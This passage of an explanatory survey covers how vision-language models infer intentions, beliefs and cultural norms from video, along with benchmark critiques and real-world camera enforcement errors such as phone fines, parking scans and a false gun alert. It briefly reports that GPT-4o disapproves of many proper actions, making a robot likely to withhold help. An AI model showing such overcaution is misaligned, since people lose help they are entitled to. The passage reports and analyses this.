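| Visual | Reads too much into a visible expression | She smiles, so she is delighted with her find |
| Logic | Invents an event | She hid the wallet there earlier |
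| Interpretation | Exaggerates a real action | She is exploiting a helpless victim |
| Knowledge | Applies a rule from outside the scene | Finders should hand wallets in, so she will |
| Attribution | Blames character instead of circumstances | She is a dishonest person |

When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were wrong, they often chose the visual or the knowledge option. A smaller open model was more likely to choose invented events. In the helicopter scene, GPT-4o picked an answer about the wind from the rotors, based on how real police operations work. The game's answer is that the helicopter makes the suspect more agitated.

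That answer is wrong in the game, but knowing how helicopters affect police operations would be useful evidence in real life. The instructions required models to disregard real-world knowledge, so the benchmark partly tests whether they can follow the rules of one fictional world. Some questions are more about the game's mechanics than about people. One asks which earlier action unlocked better lines of dialogue, and the answer is that the agent had searched the apartment and examined two tablets.

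Removing the sound lowered Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy by about 6 per cent, with the largest drops on causes and feelings. When a character stood in a friendly way but spoke threateningly, the model was more likely to rely on posture if it had no sound. Sound therefore helps in inferring intention even when every gesture is visible, which is a problem for the many systems that take only silent frames.

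The human scores come from five of the researchers, one of whom had played the game, and each question counts only one person's answer. When all five answered the same 50 questions, their individual scores ranged from 80 to 96 per cent. Gemini models also helped to write the questions, which may have favoured Gemini 3 Pro. Its score of 62 per cent on the counterfactual questions is based on only 50 of them, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent. The GPT-4o version tested dates from August 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro from 2025. The newest models have since overtaken human volunteers on other difficult video questions, so the 62 per cent is a poor guide to what current models can do.

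### Building the inference into the system

Researchers often try to improve inference by training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, 2026) compared such a model with one trained on the same questions to answer directly. On a cleaned-up set of questions about intentions, emotions and lies, the direct model scored 70.4 per cent and the reasoning model 66.9. The direct model was also nearly seven times faster.

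IntentVLM, by Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), splits the task in two, much as inverse planning does. One video-language model proposes up to five goals that could explain what a person is doing, and a second model picks the one that best fits the video. On IntentQA, a set of questions about intentions in everyday videos, the second model answered 85.2 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 57.6 per cent for the best earlier system and 78.5 per cent for people.

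This score is weak evidence about the two-stage design, because IntentQA supplied the five options and the second model only had to choose. When the full system had to come up with the intention itself, its answers were closer to the correct wording than those of a model fine-tuned to answer directly, scoring 18.9 against 13.0 on word overlap. But a Qwen3-VL model with no extra training scored 19.0, and it also did better than the full system on two measures of similarity in meaning. The generate-then-rank step therefore mostly recovered performance lost in fine-tuning. Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the person in the video is not being deceptive, which would be false for many thieves.

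SPIKE-RL is a four-step method that uses predictions to select the video frames a model should focus on, so that the model is less likely to miss a brief event such as a bid at an auction.

1. A video-language model reads a summary of the video so far, looks at the latest frames and writes several guesses about what will happen next.
2. It gives each guess a probability before seeing the next frame and another one afterwards.
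3. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the surprise score.
4. The system takes more frames from the parts of the video with high scores.

The surprise score is

S = Σ P_after × ln(P_after / P_before)

where the sum runs over the guesses. Suppose a man is crossing an icy path, and the model gives 0.8 to "he keeps walking", 0.1 to "he slips" and 0.1 to "he stops". If the next frame reverses the first two, the surprise is 1.46. If it only nudges them to 0.85 and 0.05, the surprise is 0.02. Training then rewards the guesses that lead to better captions of the whole video.

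With the same number of frames, this selection raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model on BlackSwanSuite from 67.2 to 69.5 per cent. The model's score on ExFunTube, which asks why a video is funny, rose from 68.7 to 75.7, and it gained about two to three points on two general tests. Choosing frames by the amount of visible motion was worse than spacing them evenly, so the predictions do help. They help most when the important moment breaks a pattern. A skilled pickpocket tries to avoid doing anything surprising, so SPIKE-RL might give the theft no extra frames.

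A third approach tracks what each person believes. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, and he looks there and finds nothing. She was trying to help if she thought it was there, but misleading him if she knew it was on the table. The paper's system, PIP-ToM, keeps a separate record of what each character saw, heard and did, and uses it to adjust the scores in an inverse-planning model. Evidence for an explanation multiplies a score by more than 1, and evidence against it by less than 1. Missing evidence leaves the score unchanged, so an empty cabinet counts against the magazine being there, but an unopened one does not.

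The table gives accuracy in per cent on MMToM-QA, a test with two options per question about people looking for objects in simulated homes.

| System | Beliefs | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7 | 90.3 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 |
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 |

GPT-5.4 on its own was almost always right about what a person believed, but no better than a coin toss at identifying what the person was looking for. PIP-ToM scored 90.3 per cent on goals, compared with 69.3 per cent for AutoToM, an earlier inverse-planning system. Both systems received identical records of the events, so this difference is the fairest measure of what PIP-ToM adds. Those records already listed the events in the video, so the comparison doesn't show how well the approach would cope with mistakes in perception.

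Liao and colleagues also tested the personal records separately, using 50 short stories in which somebody moves an object. When a character had not seen the move, the version without personal records identified that character's belief correctly 22 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the version with them. Both versions always identified the object's real location. The version without personal records would probably mistake the person who takes the wrong black wallet for a thief, because it would assume that the taker knew the wallet belonged to a stranger.

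### What a high intent score is evidence of

These results count against the strong claim that models only label actions. GPT-4o chose the right motive from six options 85 per cent of the time, when chance was 17 per cent. A system could not do that from the label "picking up a wallet" alone. But choosing a motive is easier than proposing one, as IntentVLM's results without options show. A model can also often choose well using little information from the footage.

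De Vries and colleagues measured how much the footage adds. They examined IntentBench, whose questions come mostly from Social-IQ 2.0, and found that about 7 per cent of them were broken. In one, the supposedly correct answer was "I do not speak Spanish". They removed these questions and any that four language models all answered correctly without video. They then trained three copies of the same small model on the same kind of question, giving each copy different information. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the remaining 1,899 questions.

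| What the model received | All questions | Is the speaker lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| The same, with a machine-written caption | 68.6 | 60.5 |
| The same, with video and sound | 69.5 | 60.7 |

Adding video and sound raised the model's score by 7.5 points over the wording of the questions and answers alone, but by only about one point over a general caption. The captioning system had not seen the questions, so it could not have picked out the details relevant to them. Either the model failed to find more in the footage than the caption provided, or most of the questions don't require more. The study tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may use the footage better.

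Footage made almost no difference in the last column, which covers people who may be hiding what they intend. This difficulty is not limited to machines, since psychologists have long found that people are only slightly better than chance at spotting lies. Inverse planning has the same weakness whether a person or a machine does the calculation, because it relies on guilty people behaving differently from innocent ones. A thief who has learned not to glance around looks like the person in the first example whose probability of theft was 2 per cent.

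## How norms and culture change what an action means

An observer can correctly infer what someone intended and still misjudge what they did. Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) recall in *Mind the Gesture* that Richard Nixon made the "OK" sign with both hands in South America, where local audiences found it offensive. Nixon presumably meant approval, but the gesture had a different meaning for his audiences, and the movement itself doesn't indicate which meaning applies.

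### One gesture, three questions

A circle of thumb and forefinger means "OK" or "perfect" in American culture but is deeply offensive in Turkey and Brazil, according to Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory*. When Yerukola and colleagues asked five people from Turkey's region to rate the sign for Turkey, all five called it hateful because of its homophobic meaning there.

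Someone who sees the sign has to work out what it communicates, to whom, and whether it is appropriate in the situation. Each answer can change without the others changing, as these invented scenes show.

| Scene | What it communicates | To whom | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diner in Chicago signals to the cook | Approval | The cook | Yes |
| A juror in Chicago signals to a witness | Approval | The witness | No |
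| A diner in Turkey signals to the cook | An insult | The cook | No |
| An American in Turkey signals to an American friend, and the cook sees it | Approval and an insult | The friend and the cook | Depends whom you ask |

The diner and the juror in Chicago communicate the same thing, but a juror should not encourage witnesses. The two diners may have the same intention and still communicate different things. In the last scene, one movement has two meanings, so a single label would leave one out.

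Yerukola and colleagues collected ratings for 288 combinations of gesture and country and tested models against them. Asked how offensive a pictured gesture was in a given country, GPT-4o flagged 87 per cent of the offensive gestures but also 58 per cent of the acceptable ones. It made the opposite error when asked whether a traveller could use a gesture for its American purpose, such as crossing their fingers in Vietnam to wish someone luck. It approved 82.8 per cent of such gestures in places where they were offensive. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since the first question suggests an offence and the second suggests the American meaning. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, but the result suggests that a score on one of these questions is not a reliable guide to scores on the others.

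What an action means can also depend on small details of the objects involved. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, and the images in each pair differ in one culturally relevant detail. In a Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi in one image and three in the other. The plate with four koi is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while the plate with three has no special meaning. A model has to label each image as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral, and it scores only if it gets both right. Guessing each label at random would succeed on one pair in nine.

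Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 25.3 per cent of pairs. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised the top score to 45.3 per cent, for GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that judging behaviour by local norms is harder for models than seeing it. That is plausible, but the descriptions are the prompts the researchers used to generate or find the images, and they may not always match the finished images that annotators labelled. People from the same country might also disagree about whether a gift is meaningful or neutral. Training on 64,000 synthetic images with explanations raised one small model's score from 14.9 to 27.7 per cent, although its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

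### Choosing the appropriate action

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests appropriateness by asking what the camera wearer in a first-person video should do next. In one clip, someone's boot is stuck in the mud. The camera wearer could help free the boot, keep a polite distance and offer encouragement, take another route, or go to dry ground and act as an anchor for the other person. Each option respects some norm, such as cooperation, politeness or safety. The answer marked correct is to go to dry ground, which helps without getting a second person stuck.

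The researchers turned clips into questions in four steps.

1. They sampled clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, taking one for each combination of setting and verb.
2. A vision-language model wrote the appropriate action and a reason for it. It then changed details of the context to produce three wrong pairs that would suit a slightly different scene. "None of the above" became the fifth option.
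3. Language models removed options that made no sense, and questions that models could answer without the video.
4. Two people checked the correct action and reason and marked which other actions were sensible. The researchers settled disagreements.

This left 1,853 questions from 1,077 videos. The main score counts a question as correct only if the model picks both the right action and the right reason. Always choosing the same option would score 25.3 per cent.

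| | Question only | With a written description | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8 | – | 53.9 |
| People | – | – | 92.4 |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the third step removed the questions that models could guess. Better descriptions might have closed more of the gap with video, since a fairly weak model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the ones used. Even with these, o3-mini did better from a description than GPT-4o did from the video. Both points weaken Rezaei and colleagues' argument that the lower scores with descriptions prove a fundamental limit of language.

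To find out why models fail, the researchers read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. They attribute more than 70 per cent of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 per cent to perception. The most common error was to treat an unsuitable action as sensible. Another was to recognise the relevant norms but prioritise the wrong one, for example by keeping a polite distance while a friend sinks into mud. Errors of reasoning and perception are harder to separate than these percentages suggest. All three wrong answers that the paper explains in detail begin with a misreading of the scene, such as mistaking housework for play, although two of them come from o3-mini, which was given only a description.

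Errors of priority made up a larger share of all errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for GPT-4o, and the share was larger again for people. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that more capable models struggle more with conflicts between norms. A simpler explanation is that better models make fewer errors of other kinds, so errors of priority make up more of a smaller total.

If models have learned norms but fail to apply the right one, giving them relevant norms might help. In the researchers' retrieval method, the model first describes the new scene. A search then finds the five most similar situations among the other EgoNormia questions, and the model receives their norms as examples before it answers. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent.

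| Examples given | Action | Reason | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 45.1 | 39.8 |
| Random situations | 51.0 | 45.7 | 41.3 |
| Five similar situations | 54.5 | 52.6 | 49.2 |

Nearly all of the 9.4-point gain on the main score depended on the examples showing similar situations. But for the action alone, random examples produced 6.1 points of the 9.6-point gain, presumably by showing the model what kind of answer scores well. Similarity mattered mostly for getting the reason right. The method also raised GPT-4o's score on 11 questions about robot footage from one correct answer to five, compared with eight for people, but 11 questions are far too few to establish how well the method transfers.

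*NormAct* (2026) provides more evidence that models often fail to retrieve norms they have learned. Its tasks have an explicit goal and an unstated norm. The models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, reached the goal in 67.3 per cent of cases but followed the norm in only 26.4 per cent. When the models inferred the relevant norms before planning, the share of tasks in which they met both the goal and the norm rose from 24.2 to 46.7 per cent.

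### Better models or an easier test

The gap between models and people looks much smaller on a newer benchmark. *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 2,000 short clips, some real and some generated, shown from a robot's point of view. Models classify each of several possible actions as proper or improper for the robot to take. The best model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 79.5 overall, while people averaged 86.9.

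Each of these numbers is an average of four measures, not a percentage of correct answers. Two of the measures are based on the majority answer and two on agreement with individual annotators. Because annotators disagree with each other, the last two lower people's score and make the gap look smaller. On macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising proper and improper actions, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 79.1 on the real clips and people scored 90.9.

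GPT-4o was tested on both RobotEQ-Video and EgoNormia, so its scores help separate model progress from test difficulty. It scored 52.6 points below people on EgoNormia but only 13.7 below them on RobotEQ-Video. Because the model was the same, most of the narrower gap comes from the test. RobotEQ-Video involves judging one action at a time, which is easier than choosing the best of several defensible actions and never requires ranking conflicting norms. Che and colleagues also removed actions on which annotators did not strongly agree. A small model that approved almost every action still scored 63.8.

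Models have improved as well. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 6.3 points more than GPT-4o on RobotEQ-Video, which is nearly half of GPT-4o's distance from people.

The format of a test can greatly affect scores. Jung and colleagues found that just adding an answer option that describes an action visible in the clip lowers accuracy on EgoNormia questions. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could judge if people in stories and images followed or broke one of five norms, and GPT-4o judged 92.5 per cent of the images correctly.

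| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| *NormViz* | Label two nearly identical images correctly | 16.3 |
| *EgoNormia* | Pick the best of five actions and the reason for it | 39.8 |
| *RobotEQ-Video* | Say whether one action is proper | 73.2 |
| *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* | Reason about five norms in images | 92.5 |

A headline such as "GPT-4o understands social norms" could cite the last row, and its opposite could cite the first.

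The overall score also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. On the real clips in RobotEQ-Video, GPT-4o caught 91.7 per cent of the improper actions but approved only 61.1 per cent of the proper ones, while people managed 89.1 and 92.5 per cent. A robot with this bias towards disapproval would rarely offend anyone but would often fail to help when it should. GPT-4o had the same bias when it rated gestures.

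### What a video implies

In *ViMU*, Li and Wang (2026) test what a video communicates beyond what it shows. They collected 588 short videos from sites such as YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok. In one, a young woman on a stage show kneels and moves her arms into an awkward pose. Someone has added the German army song "Erika" and a picture of a dog in a hat. The edit turns the pose into a joke about Nazi imagery, which viewers who don't recognise the song will probably miss.

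Each video has four questions, making 2,352 in all. A model explains the video's meaning in its own words, then picks the evidence for that meaning, the rhetorical devices and the social attitudes from lists of five categories. The table gives scores in per cent for five of the 16 models.

| Model | Meaning | Evidence | Rhetorical device | Social attitude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 65.3 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 29.5 | 46.9 |
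| Grok-4.1-Fast | 57.6 | 63.8 | 34.9 | 28.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8 | 60.3 | 38.2 | 22.4 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.2 | 67.8 | 16.6 | 21.2 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.2 | 64.5 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 36.6 |

No model averaged more than 47 per cent, and the results include no human score for comparison. GPT-5.2 was the best of all at explaining the videos and among the weaker ones at naming the devices. Li and Wang conclude that skill in general interpretation does not carry over to recognising how a video frames its message. The scoring rule offers another explanation. If P is the set of categories the model picks and G the correct set, then

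score = |P ∩ G| / |G| if every pick is correct, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the correct devices are incongruity and tone. Picking only incongruity earns 0.5 and picking both earns 1, but picking both and adding exaggeration earns nothing. Now consider a model that picks one of the five categories at random. It is right with probability |G|/5 and then earns 1/|G|, so its expected score is

(|G| / 5) × (1 / |G|) = 1/5

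or 20 per cent, however many categories are correct. GPT-5.2's 16.6 is lower than that. A model that understood nothing could beat it by naming one category each time, so the score must partly reflect how GPT-5.2 chose its answers. It may have added an extra category too often, or returned an empty list, which also earns nothing.

The categories overlap, so models are likely to pick an extra one. ViMU defines irony partly as a mismatch between expectation and outcome but files it under tone. Contrast and bait-and-switch, which also depend on a mismatch, come under incongruity. Someone can understand a joke perfectly and still hesitate between tone and incongruity, just as several verbs can fit one photograph in imSitu. Li and Wang do have evidence of a real weakness, since many models chose "literal or direct" too often and the category for coded social messages too rarely. Giving the models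 definitions of the categories hardly changed this.

GPT-5.2's score of 73.2 is an average of points for partly correct answers, so it doesn't mean that the model understood 73 per cent of the videos. A language model awards the points by comparing each answer with a reference. Of the nine points available, five are for the main message, three for the implied signal and only one for who the video is about or what it implies socially. Identifying the intended audience earns no separate points, although the "Erika" joke works only for people who know the song.

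### Who decides the right answer

GPT-5.4 wrote most of ViMU's answer key. It used sampled frames and a transcript to separate each video's literal content from its intended meaning, and assigned the categories. It then wrote the questions, reference answers and grading criteria, and revised questions that failed its own checks. Five human experts validated the result. The three models that explained the videos best all come from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5.4. They may have done well because they interpret videos in a similar way to GPT-5.4, or they may simply be better. Being from the same family as the annotator did not help GPT-5.4-mini on the devices, where it scored only 4.2 per cent.

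Nobody in this process asks the people who made the videos what they meant. In one of the paper's examples, a cartoon Newton reads under a tree while another character holds up an apple, and the video then cuts to a person flapping through a field like a bird. The joke, according to the annotation, is a goofy take on flight after a set-up about gravity. Li and Wang's caption gives a different joke, in which the apple misses Newton and physics suffers a setback. Both readings fit the footage, but a model that gave the second could lose points for missing the first.

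*VideoNorms* (2025) gives people a larger role. It uses Gemini 2.0 to suggest which norm people follow or break in a clip from an American or Chinese television show, and three annotators with the relevant cultural background correct each suggestion. Their corrections catch mistakes, but an annotator who starts from a plausible suggestion may not think of another interpretation.

Most benchmarks settle disagreements among people by majority or consensus. This is reasonable because researchers need a fixed answer to compare models, and some readings are wrong. The case is even stronger for judgements of appropriateness, because a social norm is a shared expectation. If nearly everyone in a community thinks that a robot should not read over someone's shoulder, their agreement is a large part of what makes this a norm. People's high scores on EgoNormia and RobotEQ-Video suggest that questions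 about appropriateness often have a right answer.

But the majority has to come from the community whose norms are being judged. All of EgoNormia's annotators were from the United States, and Rezaei and colleagues warn that norms elsewhere may differ. Che and colleagues used only Chinese annotators and videos with Chinese characters, which is more consistent, but a high score then applies only to that setting. Even a national majority can hide the norms of minorities. Hindus, for example, are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India, and a vote among three annotators per pair of images, as in *NormViz*, can easily miss such differences.

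Consensus filters also remove the cases where the choice of community matters most. Che and colleagues dropped actions that divided their annotators, and Li and Wang dropped ambiguous videos. Only 38.6 per cent of the annotations for *NormViz* passed its checks, which removed poor images as well as pairs without a majority label. A model can do well on the remaining data without being tested on scenes that reasonable people interpret differently.

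*Mind the Gesture* counts a gesture as offensive if three of five annotators find it at least rude, or if a single one calls it hateful. This second rule preserves the judgement of an annotator who recognises a slur that the other four don't know, but it also means that one mistaken "hateful" label is enough to mark a gesture as offensive. If each annotator independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly choosing "hateful", the probability that at least one of five would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

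Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, object to the idea of a single correct answer. They borrow the term "thick" from Ryle and Geertz. In workshops, 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India evaluated AI-generated images of their own cultures. Participants wrote the prompts, such as one for an image of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They commented on the images individually and then discussed them in a group for four hours. The researchers left "good representation" undefined so that they could learn what participants would count as one.

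Participants judged the images on many things besides accuracy, and they formed their views partly in conversation and in response to how others portray their cultures. Anonymous ratings on a fixed scale would have missed this, and categories chosen in advance can miss it too. Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers often measure diversity by skin tone, which may not be how people in a given society distinguish groups. Yadav and colleagues, who surveyed 35 papers on culture and images, similarly criticize benchmarks that mostly test the names of things. For a photograph of a Filipino rice cake, one dataset asks what it is called and when people sell it, but not who usually makes it or whether it has religious significance.

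Thick evaluation has drawbacks. A workshop takes hours, covers only a few images and produces no score for ranking models, and the loudest participant may sway the group. These workshops also used still images of cultures rather than video of people's actions. Qadri and colleagues accept that thin measures are useful for some purposes and want both kinds of evaluation.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if each applies to a different question. The majority view in the right community is good evidence of what is appropriate there but poor evidence of what an act communicates, because an insult that only one person in the room understands still communicates something to that person. Kommers and colleagues similarly hold that an act can have several meanings at once, depending on who interprets it.

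Some scoring rules already give partial credit for minority answers. In one of the RobotEQ-Video measures, if three of four annotators call an action proper, a model that agrees with them gets 0.75 and a model that disagrees gets 0.25. Che and colleagues had already removed the most disputed actions, however, so little disagreement remains for the score to reflect. The score is also the same whether the fourth annotator made a mistake or was the only one who recognised the gesture. Distinguishing these cases would require recording who gave each answer and why. For the American in Turkey, the record would then include both the friend's reading and the cook's.

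## What happens when a label triggers a decision

A benchmark can include several interpretations of a gesture, but a camera system that enforces a rule must use one, and someone may get a fine or a visit from the police as a result.

### From the camera to the fine

The Dutch police use a camera system called MONOcam to catch drivers who are holding a phone. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the software finds each number plate and the matching windscreen, then searches the driver's side for hands, mobile devices and phone holders. If it detects a hand holding a device that is not in a holder, it saves the photographs. An employee reviews each case, and if they approve it, the driver gets a fine in the post.

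| Stage | What happens | Context that could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Photographs the driver | A few more seconds of footage |
| Label | "Hand holding a device" | Other reasons to hold a hand that way |
| Threshold | Sets how high a score has to be to count | How rare the offence is, and what a mistake costs |
| Alert | Saves the photographs | Which detail caused the alert |
| Human check | An employee approves or rejects | Exceptions to the rule, and common sense |
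| Consequence | The driver gets a fine | The driver's own account |

The driver can explain only after the fine has been issued. The register lists it as a disadvantage that nobody speaks to the driver during or shortly after the offence. An officer who stops a car can ask what the driver was doing.

### Rare events and false alerts

Suppose that one clip in 10,000 shows a real incident, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of incidents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all other clips. For every 10,000 clips it raises 0.9 true alerts on average and about 100 false ones, or 111 false alerts per true one. By Bayes' rule,

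P(incident | alert) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009

So 99 per cent of the detector's alerts are false, even though it classifies 99 per cent of clips correctly. For half of its alerts to be true, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary clip in 11,000.

Human review helps, but it doesn't remove enough false alerts. With more than a hundred false alerts for each real incident, a reviewer who confirms every real incident and rejects 99 per cent of the false alerts still lets through slightly more false alerts than true ones. The reviewer also has to stay attentive through all those false alerts.

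Dutch municipalities enforce parking with camera cars that read number plates and check whether each parked car has a right to be there. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, averaged data from nine municipalities. Every 1,000 scans led to 11 fines and two objections, one of them successful. The authority assumes that one more fine was wrong but went unchallenged. On that assumption, 0.2 per cent of scans end in a wrong fine, but two fines in 11, or 18 per cent, are wrong. (The authority gives 15 per cent, probably because it worked from slightly different totals.) At 370 million scans a year, about 750,000 fines would be wrong.

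The authority's estimate for the whole country is more cautious, at over 10 per cent of fines. It is based on the share of fines that municipalities cancelled after an objection, though some of those cancellations had other causes. The data also could not show whether scan cars have made wrong fines more common than they were with wardens on foot.

### Accurate detections that mean something else

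The authority found that the software usually reads number plates accurately. Many of the mistaken fines occur because the passing car cannot record relevant circumstances, such as whether a driver is loading or unloading and may be exempt from paying. A perfect plate reader would still produce these fines, yet municipalities often judge the whole process by the plate reader's accuracy.

A 2023 French law let operators test software that analysed security footage in real time at large events, including the 2024 Olympics. The official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), makes the same distinction between technical false positives, where the detection is wrong, and operational ones, where the software correctly detects what it was set up to detect but the event doesn't matter. If a suitcase stands alone in the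 picture for a minute, an alert is technically correct, even if the owner is standing just outside the frame.

During the Olympics, the national railway company, SNCF, received 270 alerts about abandoned objects.

| What the alert was about | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not an abandoned object (station furniture, puddles, reflections) | 168 | 62% |
| Maintenance equipment, correctly detected but of no interest | 81 | 30% |
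| An object worth checking | 21 | 8% |

Not every operational false positive is a permanent limit. Better detection could remove the errors in the first row, and training on the station's own buckets and brooms might remove many of those in the second. The owner outside the frame is a harder problem, because the picture doesn't show where the owner is.

The Paris transport operator, RATP, had 1,222 correct alerts about people in forbidden areas and 324 false ones. Only 11 were operationally relevant. Flawless software would have removed the 324 false alerts but still produced more than 1,200 that were not operationally relevant. RATP attributes the low number of relevant alerts largely to the many security teams already in its stations, who could deal with an intrusion without waiting for an alert. The people detected were therefore not necessarily all harmless.

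During a trial at Willesden Green station, Transport for London used AI monitoring to look for fare evaders, and it flagged children who were walking close behind their parents, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. A child following a parent through a gate can look much like a stranger slipping through behind a paying passenger. The system probably detected the movement correctly in both cases, but the family relationship changes what the movement means.

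The same trial used a raised arm as a sign of aggression. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* quotes a report in which the operator says it wanted to include aggression but was "unable to successfully detect" it, partly for lack of training data. The system therefore alerted staff whenever somebody raised their arms, which the report calls a "common behaviour linked to acts of aggression". PoliticsHome's *Test tube* calls this a clever workaround and gives the example of people raising their hands in surrender, but adds that it sometimes produced false positives. Somebody with both hands up is more likely to be the victim than the attacker, so even an alert that correctly signals violence may point staff to the wrong person.

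### When the object was never there

The best-known enforcement errors are poor evidence for this limit. In late October 2023, a Dutch camera photographed Tim Hanssen on the A2 motorway with a hand to his head, and the police fined him €380 for using a phone. AI Incident Database's *Incident 860* records that he was scratching his head. Hanssen found the mistake by looking up the photograph. Recognising the error required seeing that his hand was empty, not knowing what he intended. In PhoneArena's *Phone camera confusion leads to a hefty fine for this driver*, another Dutch driver says she was holding an ice pack and that the photograph shows her phone in its holder.

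When Cannes tested gun detection during its 2024 film festival, outstretched arms and people scratching their noses set off many false alerts. These mistakes resemble the shortcuts that action classifiers learn, such as inferring a phone from a hand beside the ear because the two usually appear together.

In a more dangerous case, at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County on 20 October 2025, a weapon detection system called Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a student holding a bag of crisps, and police arrived and drew their guns. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education instead blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand. Either way, this was a misdetection, because there was no gun.

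Allen is Black, and his family believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race or gender. That argument is weak, since a system can make more mistakes about one group without receiving race as an input. Ruling out bias would require comparing error rates across groups.

An Australian case from 2026 is harder to classify. The Auto Exec's *Driver uses loophole to beat AI camera* (2026) reports that a driver in New South Wales overturned a $410 phone fine by showing that the phone was in a cradle on the steering wheel. The driver's hand may well have been near the phone, but the judge found that the prosecution had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that the driver was touching it.

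| Case | What the system flagged | What was happening | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch motorway, 2023 | Phone in hand | A driver scratched his head | The driver spotted it |
| Kenwood High School, 2025 | Possible gun | A student held a bag of crisps | School safety staff, but police still came |
| New South Wales, 2026 | Illegal phone use | The phone was in a cradle | A judge |
| SNCF stations, 2024 | Abandoned object | Maintenance equipment stood unattended | Video operators |
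| Dutch parking | Car with no right to park | The driver was loading | The municipality, after an objection |

Only the last two rows clearly show a correct detection with the wrong meaning. They are also the least dramatic, which may be why they attract less attention than the case of a student held at gunpoint because of a snack.

### What human reviewers miss

Every system in the table except possibly the Australian one had a person between the alert and the consequence. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the employee who checked the photograph of Hanssen also failed to notice that his hand was empty.

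Parking reviewers often work from the same limited pictures as the software. In four of the nine Dutch municipalities, reviewers worked only at a desk. Three sent a warden to unclear cases, and two always checked on the street. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that desk reviewers judge dozens of images a minute. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to assume the technology is right, could keep reviewers from noticing that they have too little information to decide. A street check is the most likely to supply the missing context, because a warden can see, for example, someone carrying boxes to a shop. Seven of the nine municipalities went without one in at least some cases.

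Drivers fined by a scan car find out by letter days later, rather than the same day from a ticket under the windscreen wiper. Meanwhile, the car may pass again and repeat the mistake. Drivers usually have to pay while their objection is pending.

Omnilert sent the Kenwood alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 school safety staff had looked at the image and correctly cancelled the alert. The principal did not notice the cancellation and reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school at 7:17. Officers arrived six minutes later. The inspector general found that users viewing the alert on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling it if they zoomed in on the student's hand. Fifteen people had received the alert, and the inspector general recommended reviewing that number.

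Review can also fail because there are too many alarms. During the Cannes festival, the city's system raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or about two a minute, and only one officer was on each shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required a visit to the scene. Results improved later in the year, after the city chose better camera positions and raised the alert thresholds. In that later period, only one alert sent officers out. They went to a Christmas market and found an unsharpened katana that somebody had won at a funfair stall.

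Operators disagree about how much the software should show a reviewer. In the French trials, it displayed the type of event but did not mark the event on the image. RATP would have liked the marking, which could explain a puzzling alert. SNCF preferred its staff to examine the whole image without being steered. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, though it probably slows the review somewhat.

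### Tasks that need little interpretation

Some of the French systems worked well. At the Paralympics, the Paris police recorded 21 detections of people or vehicles going the wrong way, none of them false, and 401 of dense crowds, 42 of them false. Direction and density are close to facts about movement, and the operator decides in advance what they mean. Even so, the software at the Nice–Cannes marathon had the direction of travel backwards, and the contractor fixed it only after the race.

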